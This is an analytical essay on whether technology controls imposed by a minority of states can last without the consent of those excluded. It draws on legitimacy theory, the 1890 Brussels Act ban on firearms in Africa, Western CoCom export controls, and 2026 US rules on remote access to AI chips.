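# How long technology controls last when a minority of states imposes them on the rest

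## What it means for a minority of states to control a technology

In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, cited a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, which occurs when a permitted buyer passes controlled goods to a forbidden one. The five countries were not themselves the target.

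Small groups of states have often tried to keep a dangerous technology from everyone else. Colonial powers tried this with modern firearms in Africa, Western governments with strategic goods during the Cold War, and the nuclear powers with the bomb. The rules they use, formal or informal, make up a control regime. An excluded state is one to which the regime denies the technology, whether or not that state has signed anything. A third country is not a target, but the rules bind it because goods or services could pass through it to a target. Whether such controls can last without the agreement of the people and governments they exclude is a practical question as well as a moral one, because a government that does not accept a rule has a reason to look for a way around it.

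### Three kinds of regime

The simplest arrangement is a supplier group, in which the states that make a technology agree not to sell it to certain other states. The Western embargo on the communist states worked this way. The excluded state is not a party to the agreement, so strictly speaking it has no rule to obey. It goes without the technology because it cannot buy it and cannot yet make it. The control depends on compliance by the group's own exporters, its less enthusiastic members, and third countries that could resell the technology.

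In an unequal treaty, states without a technology promise not to acquire it and get something in exchange, while a few other states keep it. The chief example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (Pretorius and Sauer, 2022) describes its parties as accepting a temporary discrimination between states with and without nuclear weapons, which disarmament was to end. Under such a treaty, the privileged states can cite a legal duty when a member cheats, but the other states can also press them for decades to keep their side of the bargain.

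If a state has not signed a treaty, or has withdrawn from one, the controlling states can still threaten it with sanctions, seizure of cargo or, as a last resort, military force. Most regimes combine several methods. A supplier group may refuse exports to states outside a treaty, and its strongest member often threatens third countries to make them comply.

States comply with these arrangements for different reasons. *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (Hurd, 1999) separates three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, a belief that obeying serves one's interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. Enforcement by threat relies on fear, while a treaty can draw on all three, which is its great advantage over the alternatives.

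Treaties are slow to negotiate, though, and the states that matter most may decline to sign. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) found that international law on antitrust, climate change and terrorism financing was still largely consensual. But governments increasingly bypassed it through informal and unilateral means, which are less consensual and more hierarchical. For AI, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecast a patchwork of overlapping institutions, some open to every state and others limited to narrow coalitions of countries that share values or have the relevant capabilities.

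### What consent can mean

International law starts from the principle, cited in Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, that no treaty, whatever its subject, binds a state that has not agreed to it. Helfer also recalls that governments objected loudly when the UN Secretariat suggested that certain treaties might enter into force automatically for every state that neither voted against them nor opted out.

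A signature is the clearest form of consent, but it means less if the state signed under pressure. The law treats only a rather narrow range of pressure as invalidating consent. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as quoted by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states, voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. It also denies legal effect to consent obtained by coercing a state's representative personally. Neither article mentions economic pressure such as a closed market or a cancelled loan.

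Consent that is valid in law may not be enough morally. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that consent confers legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary, and that a weak state hardly joins the World Trade Organization by choice if it would suffer serious costs by staying out. On that view, many signatures on unequal treaties confer less legitimacy than lawyers assume.

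Acquiescence is weaker still. A government may comply without ever agreeing, out of fear, out of habit or because it sees no alternative, and to outsiders this looks much like agreement. Pretorius and Sauer therefore refuse to treat an absence of open dispute as evidence that a regime is legitimate. They note that when the consequences of leaving are too severe and complaints are ignored, discontent takes other forms, such as passive or symbolic resistance. Open refusal is easy to identify, because the government declares that the rule does not bind it and acts accordingly.

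Consent can also become outdated, because a government may have signed a treaty fifty years ago on terms that its successors would not accept. This is one reason Buchanan and Keohane ask for ongoing consent and suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties behind an institution.

A government may sign an agreement on behalf of a population it does not represent. Many states systematically violate their citizens' rights, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that such a state has no legitimacy to pass on to an institution by consenting to it. Elected governments do better, but the chain of delegation from voter to minister to international official can grow so long that voters have only nominal influence over the official's decisions. Elected governments among the suppliers also answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners they refuse to supply.

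Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that a control needs everybody's agreement, because that requirement would give tyrannies a veto over institutions that protect other people. They add that weak states, which form the majority in multilateral bodies, generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them. This is a fair defence of bodies in which weak states have seats, but it does much less to justify a supplier group, where they have none.

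### Four measures of durability

How long a control regime lasts depends on the measure used. It could be how long the rules stay in force, how long excluded states go without the technology, how long the suppliers stay united, or how long enforcement stays affordable. A regime can do well on one measure and badly on another, and disputes over whether a control "worked" are often about which measure to use.

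Whether the rules still exist is the easiest measure to check and the least informative. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, Washington's worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, stayed in the regulations until November 2026, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security nobody ever enforced it. International organisations can also stop functioning without formally ending. Pretorius and Sauer cite a count by which a third of all those founded since 1815 no longer exist. Some dissolved formally, while others faded because their members stopped complying, so their end has no clear date.

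Controls are normally meant to keep a technology from other states, but it is hard to observe whether they do. Smuggling is hidden, and a state may lack a weapon simply because it never wanted one or never had the engineers to build it. Delay also makes success harder to judge, since a regime that holds a rival back for ten years and then fails may have done exactly what its founders hoped.

Controls strain unity among suppliers from the start, because every member gives up sales and a member that sells while the others abstain can have the market to itself. The suppliers can therefore become divided while the rules are still in force and the excluded state still lacks the technology.

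Enforcing controls takes inspectors and customs officers, reduces exports, causes quarrels with allies and sometimes risks war. Where compliance rests mainly on coercion, Hurd expects enormous spending on enforcement and surveillance, and little obedience when the enforcer isn't watching. Each use of force or punishment also breeds resentment, which makes voluntary compliance less likely the next time. Over the long run, he argues, coercive systems either collapse or become less coercive as those in charge make some of their practices legitimate. He draws this largely from studies of domestic societies and organisations, so it is only a hypothesis when applied to arms and chips.

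### Tests of legitimacy

Legitimacy, in the descriptive sense, is the belief among those bound by a rule that they ought to obey it, apart from fear or reward. Philosophers also use the word to mean that the rule-maker really has a right to rule, and Buchanan and Keohane write mainly about this second sense. The two meanings are connected because people usually have reasons for believing a rule is rightful, and an outsider can examine those reasons. Pretorius and Sauer do this for the NPT, using a scheme from the political theorist David Beetham. They compare what the treaty has delivered with the expectations that justified it, and do not survey what governments feel about it.

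Four tests recur in this literature. One is lawful origin, meaning that whoever made the rule had the authority to do so and followed the proper procedure. A government passes this test fairly easily when it decides what may leave its own ports, but it has a harder case when it regulates what a foreign company does with the goods abroad.

Another test is whether the states affected by a control have a say in making it. Beetham's scheme includes the expectation that institutions follow procedures their members accept as fair. Excluded states have no vote in a supplier group, and this is commonly their strongest grievance.

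Controls on a technology also divide benefits and burdens among states. Buchanan and Keohane explain this with the example of pollution, where people care both whether a regulation cleans the air for all and whether it shares the costs fairly. In technology control, the burden is going without the technology and perhaps paying for inspections. The benefit may be a safer world, or access to peaceful uses that the suppliers have promised.

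The remaining test is whether an institution achieves the purposes for which states set it up, and does better than the available alternatives. Suppliers and excluded governments may judge this differently, since suppliers count the weapons that did not spread, while excluded governments count the industries they could not build and the promises that have not been kept.

A regime can fail one of these tests and still deserve support. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately make legitimacy a lower standard than justice, partly because people disagree about what justice requires and partly because progress towards it needs working institutions. At a minimum, they require that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. They also argue that legitimacy should matter to someone interested only in durability, because support based on moral reasons may prove more stable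 than support based on interests, which shift, or threats, which are not always credible. Whether this holds for technology controls is an empirical question.

### How the excluded resist

A government that rejects a control can refuse to join, which leaves it free of any treaty obligation, or withdraw if it has already signed. It can get the goods by diversion, through front companies or cooperative middlemen, or buy from willing suppliers outside the group. It can also turn to domestic substitution and make the goods at home, usually later and at greater expense. It can retaliate by withholding something the controlling states need or by punishing their firms. It can help found rival institutions; the Carnegie Endowment warns that overlapping bodies give dissatisfied states more room to shop between forums or to set up new ones that undermine the old. It can also argue before courts, assemblies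 and the public that the control is unlawful or unjust.

These methods weaken different parts of a control regime. Diversion and substitution give excluded states the technology, sometimes without changing any of the rules. Retaliation weakens unity among the suppliers because it usually hurts some of them more than others. Moral argument alone does not get an excluded state reactors or chips, but it can make enforcement harder by making third countries reluctant to cooperate.

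Withdrawal is the most drastic step for a signatory, but states leave international organisations more often than one might expect. Pretorius and Sauer cite a count of 200 departures since 1945. In Beetham's terms, leaving takes some legitimacy away from a regime, as well as showing that it has already lost some. Most discontented states complain first, or complain while preparing to leave, and if the privileged members make concessions, the dispute can strengthen the regime.

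### Chokepoints, dual-use goods and AI chips

A minority of states can control a technology only if the majority cannot easily make it. Suppliers are in the best position when they hold a chokepoint, a stage of production so concentrated that whoever controls it can deny the product to others. Few governments then need to agree, and few factories need to be monitored. But this concentration also gives excluded states a strong motive to build a second source, so using a chokepoint may shorten the time it lasts.

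Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, are harder to control. Refusing to supply them deprives hospitals and shops as well as armies, which raises a question of fairness, and lawful civilian trade can provide cover for diversion. Suppliers can try to permit one use and forbid the other, but then they must know what the customer is doing. The November 2026 chip rule, for example, exempts data centres' work on commercial recommender systems, the software online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the restrictions by pointing to weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, but similar hardware can be used for those purposes and for the exempt work.

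AI chips are high-performance processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Training means passing enormous amounts of data through a program and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. The chips suit this work because they do many simple calculations at once. American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip.

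A developer needs computing power, or compute, and can get it without owning the chips that supply it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the usual method, in which a customer rents capacity in another company's data centre and receives no hardware, software or technology. Companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s, but according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries, which brought third countries into a dispute between two powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the new rule is meant to close this route. "Super intelligence" in that title is the Trump administration's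 term for AI in general; elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Training an AI model produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the file of weights can run the model, given enough compute. Some developers keep the weights secret and sell access, while others release "open-weight" models that anyone can download. US regulations briefly included an export control on certain model weights, which the November 2026 rule removed, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Weights cross borders as data, so customs officers can't count them as they would chips in a crate, and no government can recall copies that strangers have downloaded.

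## The 1890 ban on selling modern firearms in Africa

On 2 July 1890 seventeen governments signed the General Act of the Brussels Conference, a treaty against the African slave trade. Six of its articles dealt with guns. They prohibited importing firearms, especially rifles, into most of Africa south of the Sahara. The ban covered the area between 20° north and 22° south, from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean, including islands up to 100 nautical miles offshore. Perhaps a hundred million people lived there, though there was no census.

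Twelve of the signatories were European states. The others were the United States, the Ottoman Empire, Persia, Zanzibar and the Independent State of the Congo, whose sovereign was the king of the Belgians. Most people inside the zone had no government taking part in the negotiations.

### Flintlocks for sale, rifles in the warehouse

The American text, govinfo's *General Act—Slave Trade*, shows how the signatories meant to ban rifles and breech-loaders while still allowing the older trade gun. A rifle has spiral grooves in its barrel that spin the bullet and make it fly straight. A breech-loader takes its cartridge at the rear, so a soldier can reload it quickly. The trade gun was a smoothbore musket, loaded from the muzzle and fired by a flint's spark.

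Importers had to deposit every firearm in a public warehouse, at their own cost and risk, and could take nothing out without the colonial government's permission. Officials were to refuse permission for rifles, magazine guns and breech-loaders, whole or in parts, and for their cartridges. Only smoothbore flintlocks and common "trade powder" could go on sale. The local authorities chose the districts where these could be sold, always leaving out those where the slave trade continued. Dealers had to report every six months where their stock had gone. Each government promised to punish offenders with fines or prison and to share information with the others. The arrangement was to run for twelve years and then renew every two years unless a signatory gave notice or asked for a revision.

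A rifle could enter lawfully in two ways. A trusted person, or a traveller vouched for by his government, could get a five-year permit for a stamped and registered weapon, and governments could arm their own forces as they pleased. A colonial government could therefore import magazine rifles for its garrison through the same port where its officials refused them to a neighbouring ruler. *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade* (Cooper, 2018) describes the system as managing which grades of people could own, trade and use which grades of weapon.

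The signatories justified the ban on humanitarian grounds, declaring that guns played a leading part in slave raiding and in wars between African peoples, and that the African population could not survive unless the trade was restricted. But the treaty's list of the best means against slavery starts with colonial administration, followed by fortified stations, railways, steamboats, telegraph lines and mobile columns of troops, and puts the restriction on modern firearms last. *Zoning Control* (2022) argues that the treaty's zones gave European states a legal justification for colonial rule and at times obliged them to extend it. According to *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa* (Brahm 2021), the ban served joint imperial interests and arose partly from events in East Africa and a naval blockade there. Britain, Germany, Italy and Portugal had taken part in the blockade, which targeted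 arms imports.

The volume of the trade helps explain the alarm. Old Africa's *Arms Trade in East Africa*, a popular magazine article, puts imports into East Africa at 80,000 to 100,000 guns a year by 1888, a figure best read as an order of magnitude. Beachey's *The Arms Trade in East Africa in the Late Nineteenth Century* (1962) calls the unrestricted traffic one of the most important problems facing European administrators, missionaries and traders. Missionaries could support the same rule as administrators because they feared slave raiders, while administrators feared a rising.

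Two African rulers were nominally represented at the Brussels conference, both by Europeans. The sultan of Zanzibar's delegates, Sir John Kirk and William Goehring, also represented Britain and Germany respectively. Italy claimed to represent Menelik II of Ethiopia.

### How Menelik got his rifles

Arms were reaching Menelik before the conference met. *Restrictions on the trade in arms, &c., on the Red Sea*, a British paper of 1887 in the Qatar Digital Library, describes weapons passing through British Aden and the French port of Obock on their way to Shoa, his kingdom in central Ethiopia. British officials worried that some would end up with the Danakil and Somali peoples along the route. Britain and France drafted a convention to control the traffic and reached an arrangement in February 1888. Two years later Queen Victoria wrote to Menelik that the arrangement no longer applied to arms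 for his dominions.

In 1889, Menelik signed a treaty of friendship with Italy, the *Treaty of Wuchale*. The Amharic text of Article 17 allowed him to use Italy's services in dealing with other powers, but the Italian text required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Rome, as the encyclopedia entry *Addis Ababa, Treaty of* explains. Italy proclaimed a protectorate on that basis, and Menelik protested.

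Menelik asked Italy to act for him at the Brussels conference. The Italian government later quoted his letter to its prime minister, Francesco Crispi, in a circular that Fava forwarded to Washington (*Baron Fava to Mr. Gresham*). Menelik wrote that he did not object to reforms adopted by the Christian powers, and in the same sentence begged Crispi to see that his state was not deprived of the arms it needed. Italy treated the letter as advance approval of everything the conference decided. It reads more like conditional consent, given through an agent whose interests on arms were opposed to his own.

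But joining the Act also gave Menelik rights. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, explained in November 1890 that because Ethiopia had joined, it could receive arms for the use of its authorities, though not for sale. Under the treaty's transit rule, a signatory holding the coast could not normally refuse passage to arms for the authorities of an inland power that had joined and had no port. It could stop modern weapons only temporarily, in exceptional cases where disturbances inland threatened its own safety.

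The rule required a declaration from the government that held the inland territory, so the legality of a rifle shipment could depend on who represented Ethiopia. Menelik could certify his own purchases if he did. If Italy did, it could refuse to certify them and use the Act to disarm a ruler it claimed as its dependent.

The rifles came mainly through the French port of Jibuti (now Djibouti) and went inland to Harar. In a letter of October 1891 (Qatar Digital Library, *File 869/1904 Pt 1 'Arms Traffic'*), the Government of India said that this trade had begun in 1889 and had lately grown a great deal. It feared for the British protectorate on the Somali coast and complained that France took all the profit while Britain would bear most of the trouble. But it accepted that London might be unable to do much at once, given Salisbury's reading of the treaty.

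France had a commercial reason to sell and also a political one, because it was Italy's main rival in the Mediterranean. Menelik also imported modern weapons from Russia and Turkey, which, like France, had signed the Act. Menelik used the long quarrel over the protectorate to buy arms and rally support at home. He paid for much of the weaponry with the proceeds of trading and raiding expeditions around Ethiopia's borders.

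The raids gave Italy its best argument for an embargo. About a year before the decisive battle, the foreign minister, Baron Blanc, asked all the signatories to stop arms reaching Ethiopia. He argued that the Brussels Act itself obliged them to do so, regardless of Menelik's hostility to Italy. Fava enclosed Blanc's charges that Menelik had returned to slave hunting on an enormous scale, had marched off tens of thousands of captives from one campaign and was levying a dollar on each slave his soldiers brought into Shoa. Italy was preparing to subdue Menelik, so its numbers are suspect. But if raiding helped pay for the rifles, the link the signatories had asserted between guns and slavery was real.

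On 1 March 1896 Menelik's army defeated the Italians under General Oreste Baratieri at Adwa. According to 1914-1918-online, Italy had felt strong enough to force the "rebelling" protectorate into its colonial order. The number of rifles Menelik had then is hard to estimate reliably; the British officials who followed the arms trade in 1891 wrote of "large quantities".

Modern rifles were probably necessary for Ethiopia's victory over Italy, since an army with only the flintlocks that the treaty left on sale would have been at a severe disadvantage. The rifles alone do not explain the victory. Menelik already ruled a state that could raise revenue and conduct diplomacy with several European governments at once, and he had spent the years of negotiation building support among his own people. Without these he could not have bought the rifles or raised an army to use them. The ban failed against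 the African ruler best placed to defeat it, largely because some of the states that made it had more to gain from an armed Ethiopia than from an Italian colonial success.

Britain then dealt with Emperor Menelik as a sovereign. Their 1897 treaty let arms for him pass through British territory, on the conditions set at Brussels. In return, he agreed to help enforce the controls by keeping arms from crossing Ethiopia to the Mahdists, Britain's enemies in Sudan.

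### Muscat and the dhow trade

Muscat, in Oman, offered a second route. It lay outside the Brussels zone, so the ban did not cover its arms market. Dhows, the small sailing vessels of the Indian Ocean, could carry guns from Arabian ports to long stretches of African coast without customs houses. The British records on the traffic include representations from British Indian merchants at Muscat in 1903, so the trade Britain was trying to police also concerned people under its own protection.

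Britain responded with naval patrols and pressure on local rulers. In the Gulf, it negotiated unequal treaties with authorities whose territory it considered vital. Officials in the region used secret agents, inspected local boats and sent punitive expeditions. Qatar Digital Library's *File 869/1904 Pt 3 'Arms traffic'* contains naval reports on patrols from Aden and a 1908 blockade of the Warsangli coast in Somalia. Traders adapted by moving their routes, changing flags and finding new contractors.

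Flags made searches particularly difficult, because the crew of a dhow flying the French flag could object to a search by a British or Italian officer. Britain, France and Italy tried to settle the matter in an agreement in December 1906. McCormick sent its text to Washington in *Ambassador McCormick to the Secretary of State*. Each power agreed that when its dhows were in another's territorial waters, the local authorities there could apply their own controls to them. The three also promised to exchange yearly lists of the dhows entitled to fly their flags and to have owners mark the boats so that officers could recognise them from a distance.

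The same agreement tightened the rules for Ethiopia. Permits would go only to shipments that the Ethiopian government requested, with the recipients named, the weapons listed and a certificate that none was for sale. Emperor Menelik kept his access, while private buyers now needed his government's approval. This bargain was more realistic than Italy's embargo because it gave Menelik a reason to cooperate, since he too might prefer that rifles not reach his rivals.

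The three powers that held the coast around Ethiopia did not agree on these controls until sixteen years after the Act was signed. Until then, each port could undercut the others.

### Where the ban held

Historians have often judged the Act ineffective, and the enforcement record in East Africa, South Asia and the Middle East supports much of that judgement. Colonial governments had weak infrastructure and long borders, and arms dealers worked through networks that crossed empires. Local people also had reasons to resist. They used guns for hunting and self-defence as well as war, and chiefs lost standing when outsiders decided who could carry one.

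Cooper disputes the view that the Act failed. He argues that governments implemented it more extensively than scholars have recognised, and that it was part of a much wider effort to keep firearms from colonial subjects. By his account, imperial states had been passing laws against the circulation of guns in their colonies since about the middle of the nineteenth century, especially on the frontiers, so the late nineteenth century was not an age of free trade in arms. He sees the treaty as coordinating and extending these laws.

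The ban was most likely to work where one colonial government controlled both the port and the inland territory behind it. Importers had to use that government's warehouse, buyers needed its permit, and its police could search both. Rulers less powerful than Menelik were also less able to refuse. On the Red Sea and Somali coasts, Italy obtained declarations from the sultan of Obbia, the sultan of the Migertini and the Danakil chiefs accepting the Brussels rules on slaves, arms and spirits under Italian supervision. Blanc claimed that they kept their word, but he was an interested party, and a promise to a protecting power with warships offshore is close to acquiescence, which can be mistaken for consent.

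However, a low number of rifles does not prove that the ban worked, because some buyers had shown little interest in rifles before it. Around the Congo estuary, in the decades before the treaty, African buyers consistently preferred the old flintlock. Flints were easy to find, while the percussion caps that newer muskets needed often were not, and local smiths could work the soft iron of a trade gun. The flintlock's heavy charge also made the noise that people wanted at funerals. According to one trader, everyone who carried a gun in the river port of Boma in 1878 carried a flintlock. The treaty still allowed these customers to buy flintlocks. It also left a market for the gunmakers of Liège, who had overtaken Birmingham's as suppliers to that coast and whose country, Belgium, hosted the conference.

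Governments kept adding rules while the Act was in force. Archivführer Kolonialzeit's *Einführung von Feuerwaffen und Munition in Afrika* records a protocol of July 1908 in which Britain, France, Germany, Portugal, Spain and the Congo state prohibited imports of firearms and ammunition. The protocol may show that these governments were still committed to the controls, or that the earlier rules had not been enough.

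### Saint-Germain, Geneva and Ethiopia's objection

The Brussels Act lasted until the end of the First World War, almost thirty years after its signature. It ended because the victorious powers replaced it with the Saint-Germain convention of 1919, not because those it excluded brought it down. The new convention revised the act's arms provisions and made them part of a general programme of disarmament under the League of Nations. The victorious powers agreed among themselves to honour the convention informally. They also kept the idea of special zones with stricter rules and extended it from Africa to the Middle East.

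Ethiopia faced these rules again when it applied to join the League, which admitted it in 1923. A 1935 New Zealand newspaper article, *The Treaties with Abyssinia* (Papers Past), describes how a committee of seven members, including Britain, France and Italy, found Ethiopia to be a sovereign state with a stable government and well-defined frontiers. The committee still made admission depend on a declaration in which Ethiopia accepted obligations from the Saint-Germain convention. *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States* discusses the legal historian Rose Parfitt's view that such special obligations made Ethiopia's inferiority part of the terms of its membership, but offers a somewhat different reading itself. By signing, Ethiopia gave more consent than Menelik had in 1890, but refusing would have left it outside the League with Italian colonies on its borders.

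The dispute became public over the next treaty, a convention on the arms trade produced by a League conference at Geneva in June 1925. Qatar Digital Library's *League of Nations, Conference for the Supervision of the International Trade* (1925) includes a separate annex on supervision within the special zones. Ethiopia objected to being placed in such a zone, both because of the effect on its arms supply and because League members were supposed to be equals, while the zones had begun as a way of governing colonies.

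Two other states without large arms industries, Persia (which had signed the Brussels Act) and El Salvador, used the League's disarmament talks to press for equality between states that made weapons and states that had to buy them. Non-nuclear states later made a similar charge of discrimination against the nuclear treaty. The producers were slow to give up the idea of special zones, which according to *Zoning Control* were still under discussion in the early years of the United Nations.

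## Western export controls on the communist states, 1949–1994

In November 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed, without a treaty, to form the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its purpose was to keep weapons, nuclear materials and advanced industrial goods from the communist states. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953.

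The excluded states were the Soviet Union, its European allies, China and North Korea, which together had more than 800 million people in 1950, about a third of the world's population. The embargo lasted until 1994, although their governments never agreed to it.

### A committee without a treaty

CoCom met in Paris and kept its work secret. It may never have had a written founding agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. Members had no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions, so decisions had to be unanimous. Each government applied them through its own export law, and a firm that broke them could be punished only under national law.

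The committee kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use products such as jet engines and computers. Members embargoed some of these goods, limited the quantity of others, and allowed sales of the rest if the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them. By one count, the embargo list had 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War, 170 in August 1954 and 149 in 1976.

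A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek a one-time exception. The committee's representatives considered these requests every week, and any one of them could block a sale, but they rarely did. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, the committee had refused 31 by the time of the count, though many were still pending. The United States had objected to 30 of the 31. It also submitted about half of all requests, which led its allies to complain of hypocrisy. It submitted so many mainly because American firms led the world in computers.

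American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion of it, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe. In the Battle Act of 1951, Washington threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods east, but it never did. American control over re-exports lasted longer than the aid. A French firm that had bought an American product under licence needed a new licence from Washington to resell it to the Soviet Union.

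### Why the allies stayed

Members still found CoCom useful in the late 1970s, long after the aid had ended. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan told the Office of Technology Assessment that they would restrict military exports even without it. Members also kept some freedom to act on their own, since they could override a refusal by claiming a national interest, though this happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. Japan could cite the list as a convenient reason for refusing to sell China ships or aircraft. Exporters had reason to watch for cheating, since they did not want a rival to win a sale they had given up.

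Secrecy also helped the controls last. West German officials thought that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because some members, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge it publicly. Parliamentary ratification would also have forced governments to defend the embargo in open debate. The controls thus largely lacked the informed consent of voters in the states that imposed them, as well as the consent of the excluded states.

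The members agreed much less about civilian goods. American officials generally wanted broader and deeper restrictions than their allies did. Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, traces this to differences in how much each side gained from eastern trade, whether it thought controls were useful, and how it understood the link between trade and security. The worst quarrels came when the United States tried to extend the embargo beyond what the others accepted.

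### Britain drops the China differential

During the Korean War the allies created a separate committee for trade with China and North Korea, with stricter rules than those for the Soviet Union. The extra restrictions became known as the China differential. The differential widened in 1954, when CoCom shortened its lists for the Soviet bloc (Kalijarvi, 1957, *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)*). The United States itself banned all trade with China.

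British officials argued that China could get essential goods through Eastern Europe, and that ministers could no longer defend the logic of the rules in Parliament (CIA's *British Considerations of the Reduction of East-West Trade Controls*). If they were right, British exporters were losing business without depriving China of much. In January 1956 Britain told the United States that it wanted to end the whole differential within a year. The United States agreed to review the China list but insisted on keeping the differential.

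Britain then used the exceptions procedure to sell China goods that the Soviet bloc could already buy. As pressure from Parliament grew, the British ambassador warned Washington in April 1957 that more than 100 MPs from both sides of the House supported a motion deploring the damage to British exports (*Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia)*).

On 30 May 1957 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. He told Parliament that the allies had discussed the matter for three weeks, and an opposition MP replied that the discussions had gone on for more than three years (Hansard 1957). Lloyd expected most other members to follow Britain, and the difference between the lists ended that year.

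Britain stayed in CoCom and continued to embargo sales to China of goods that the Soviet Union could not buy either. This common list survived for decades, although the stricter rules for China had lasted only a few years. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, later reminded the National Security Council of the bitterness the dispute had caused and warned that an isolated American position would endanger relations with allies (ICAAD).

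### The Siberian gas pipeline

The United States had already tried to stop a Soviet pipeline in 1962, when it sought an embargo on large-diameter steel pipe. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan continued to sell. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

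A larger dispute began after Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981. President Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban threatened a planned 5,700-kilometre pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. RFE/RL puts the pipeline's planned initial volume at 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year, enough to raise the Soviet share of gas imports to about 30% in West Germany and France and 40% in Italy. Washington feared its allies would become dependent on Soviet energy.

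European firms had contracts to build the compressors that would push the gas along the pipe, but they relied on rotors patented by General Electric. The December ban stopped General Electric from exporting these rotors (Congressional Research Service, 1982). However, the French company Alsthom could still make them under a General Electric licence. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology. The administration relied partly on licence agreements in which the European firms had promised to follow US export rules, according to another Congressional Research Service (1982) paper.

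The ban directly affected more than 20 companies in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany, by Bruegel's count. Their governments objected that Washington was applying its law abroad and interfering with contracts already signed. All four said they would defy the ban. France ordered a subsidiary of the American company Dresser Industries to deliver its compressors. In Scotland, John Brown Engineering's equipment was being loaded onto a Soviet freighter in September while Washington prepared sanctions against the firm (Papers Past).

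Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before, so the United States was also asking Europeans to bear costs that it had spared its own farmers. Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, argues that this damaged the legitimacy of the pipeline sanctions.

Reagan lifted the measures in November 1982, after talks among the allies on economic relations with the East. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, welcomed the end of "heavy penalties" on firms that were trying to fulfil their contracts (Hansard (1982)). The measures had hurt European companies without making their governments treat US policy as binding.

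### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The next big dispute was over a sale that the exporters' own governments prohibited. In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections arranged to buy four milling machines for $17.4 million from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. The machines could cut propellers up to 30 feet across and moved along nine axes at once. CoCom banned sales of machines with more than two axes. The extra precision made propellers smoother, which made submarines quieter.

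King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how both suppliers deceived their governments. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model for civilian use. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its government that they were for less advanced machines. The equipment went to the Baltic factory in Leningrad. In 1983, Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more machines, each with five axes.

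There are two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the trading company that had brokered it tried to blackmail those involved, then contacted CoCom. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. The affair was public by 1987, and Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed important documents about the sales.

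Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. A Tokyo court fined the company $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences. Members of the US Congress proposed much harsher punishment, including a two-to-five-year ban on all Toshiba products. The Reagan administration opposed their bills, arguing that the real problem was weak national export controls (Reagan Library (1987)). Japanese officials protested that enforcement was their responsibility.

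Congress eventually passed sanctions, and in December 1988 Reagan banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. The ban exempted some earlier contracts, as a customs ruling in TariffLens' *Toshiba-Kongsberg Sanctions; Contract or Binding Agreement Exception* (1991) shows. It was far narrower than the ban Congress had first considered.

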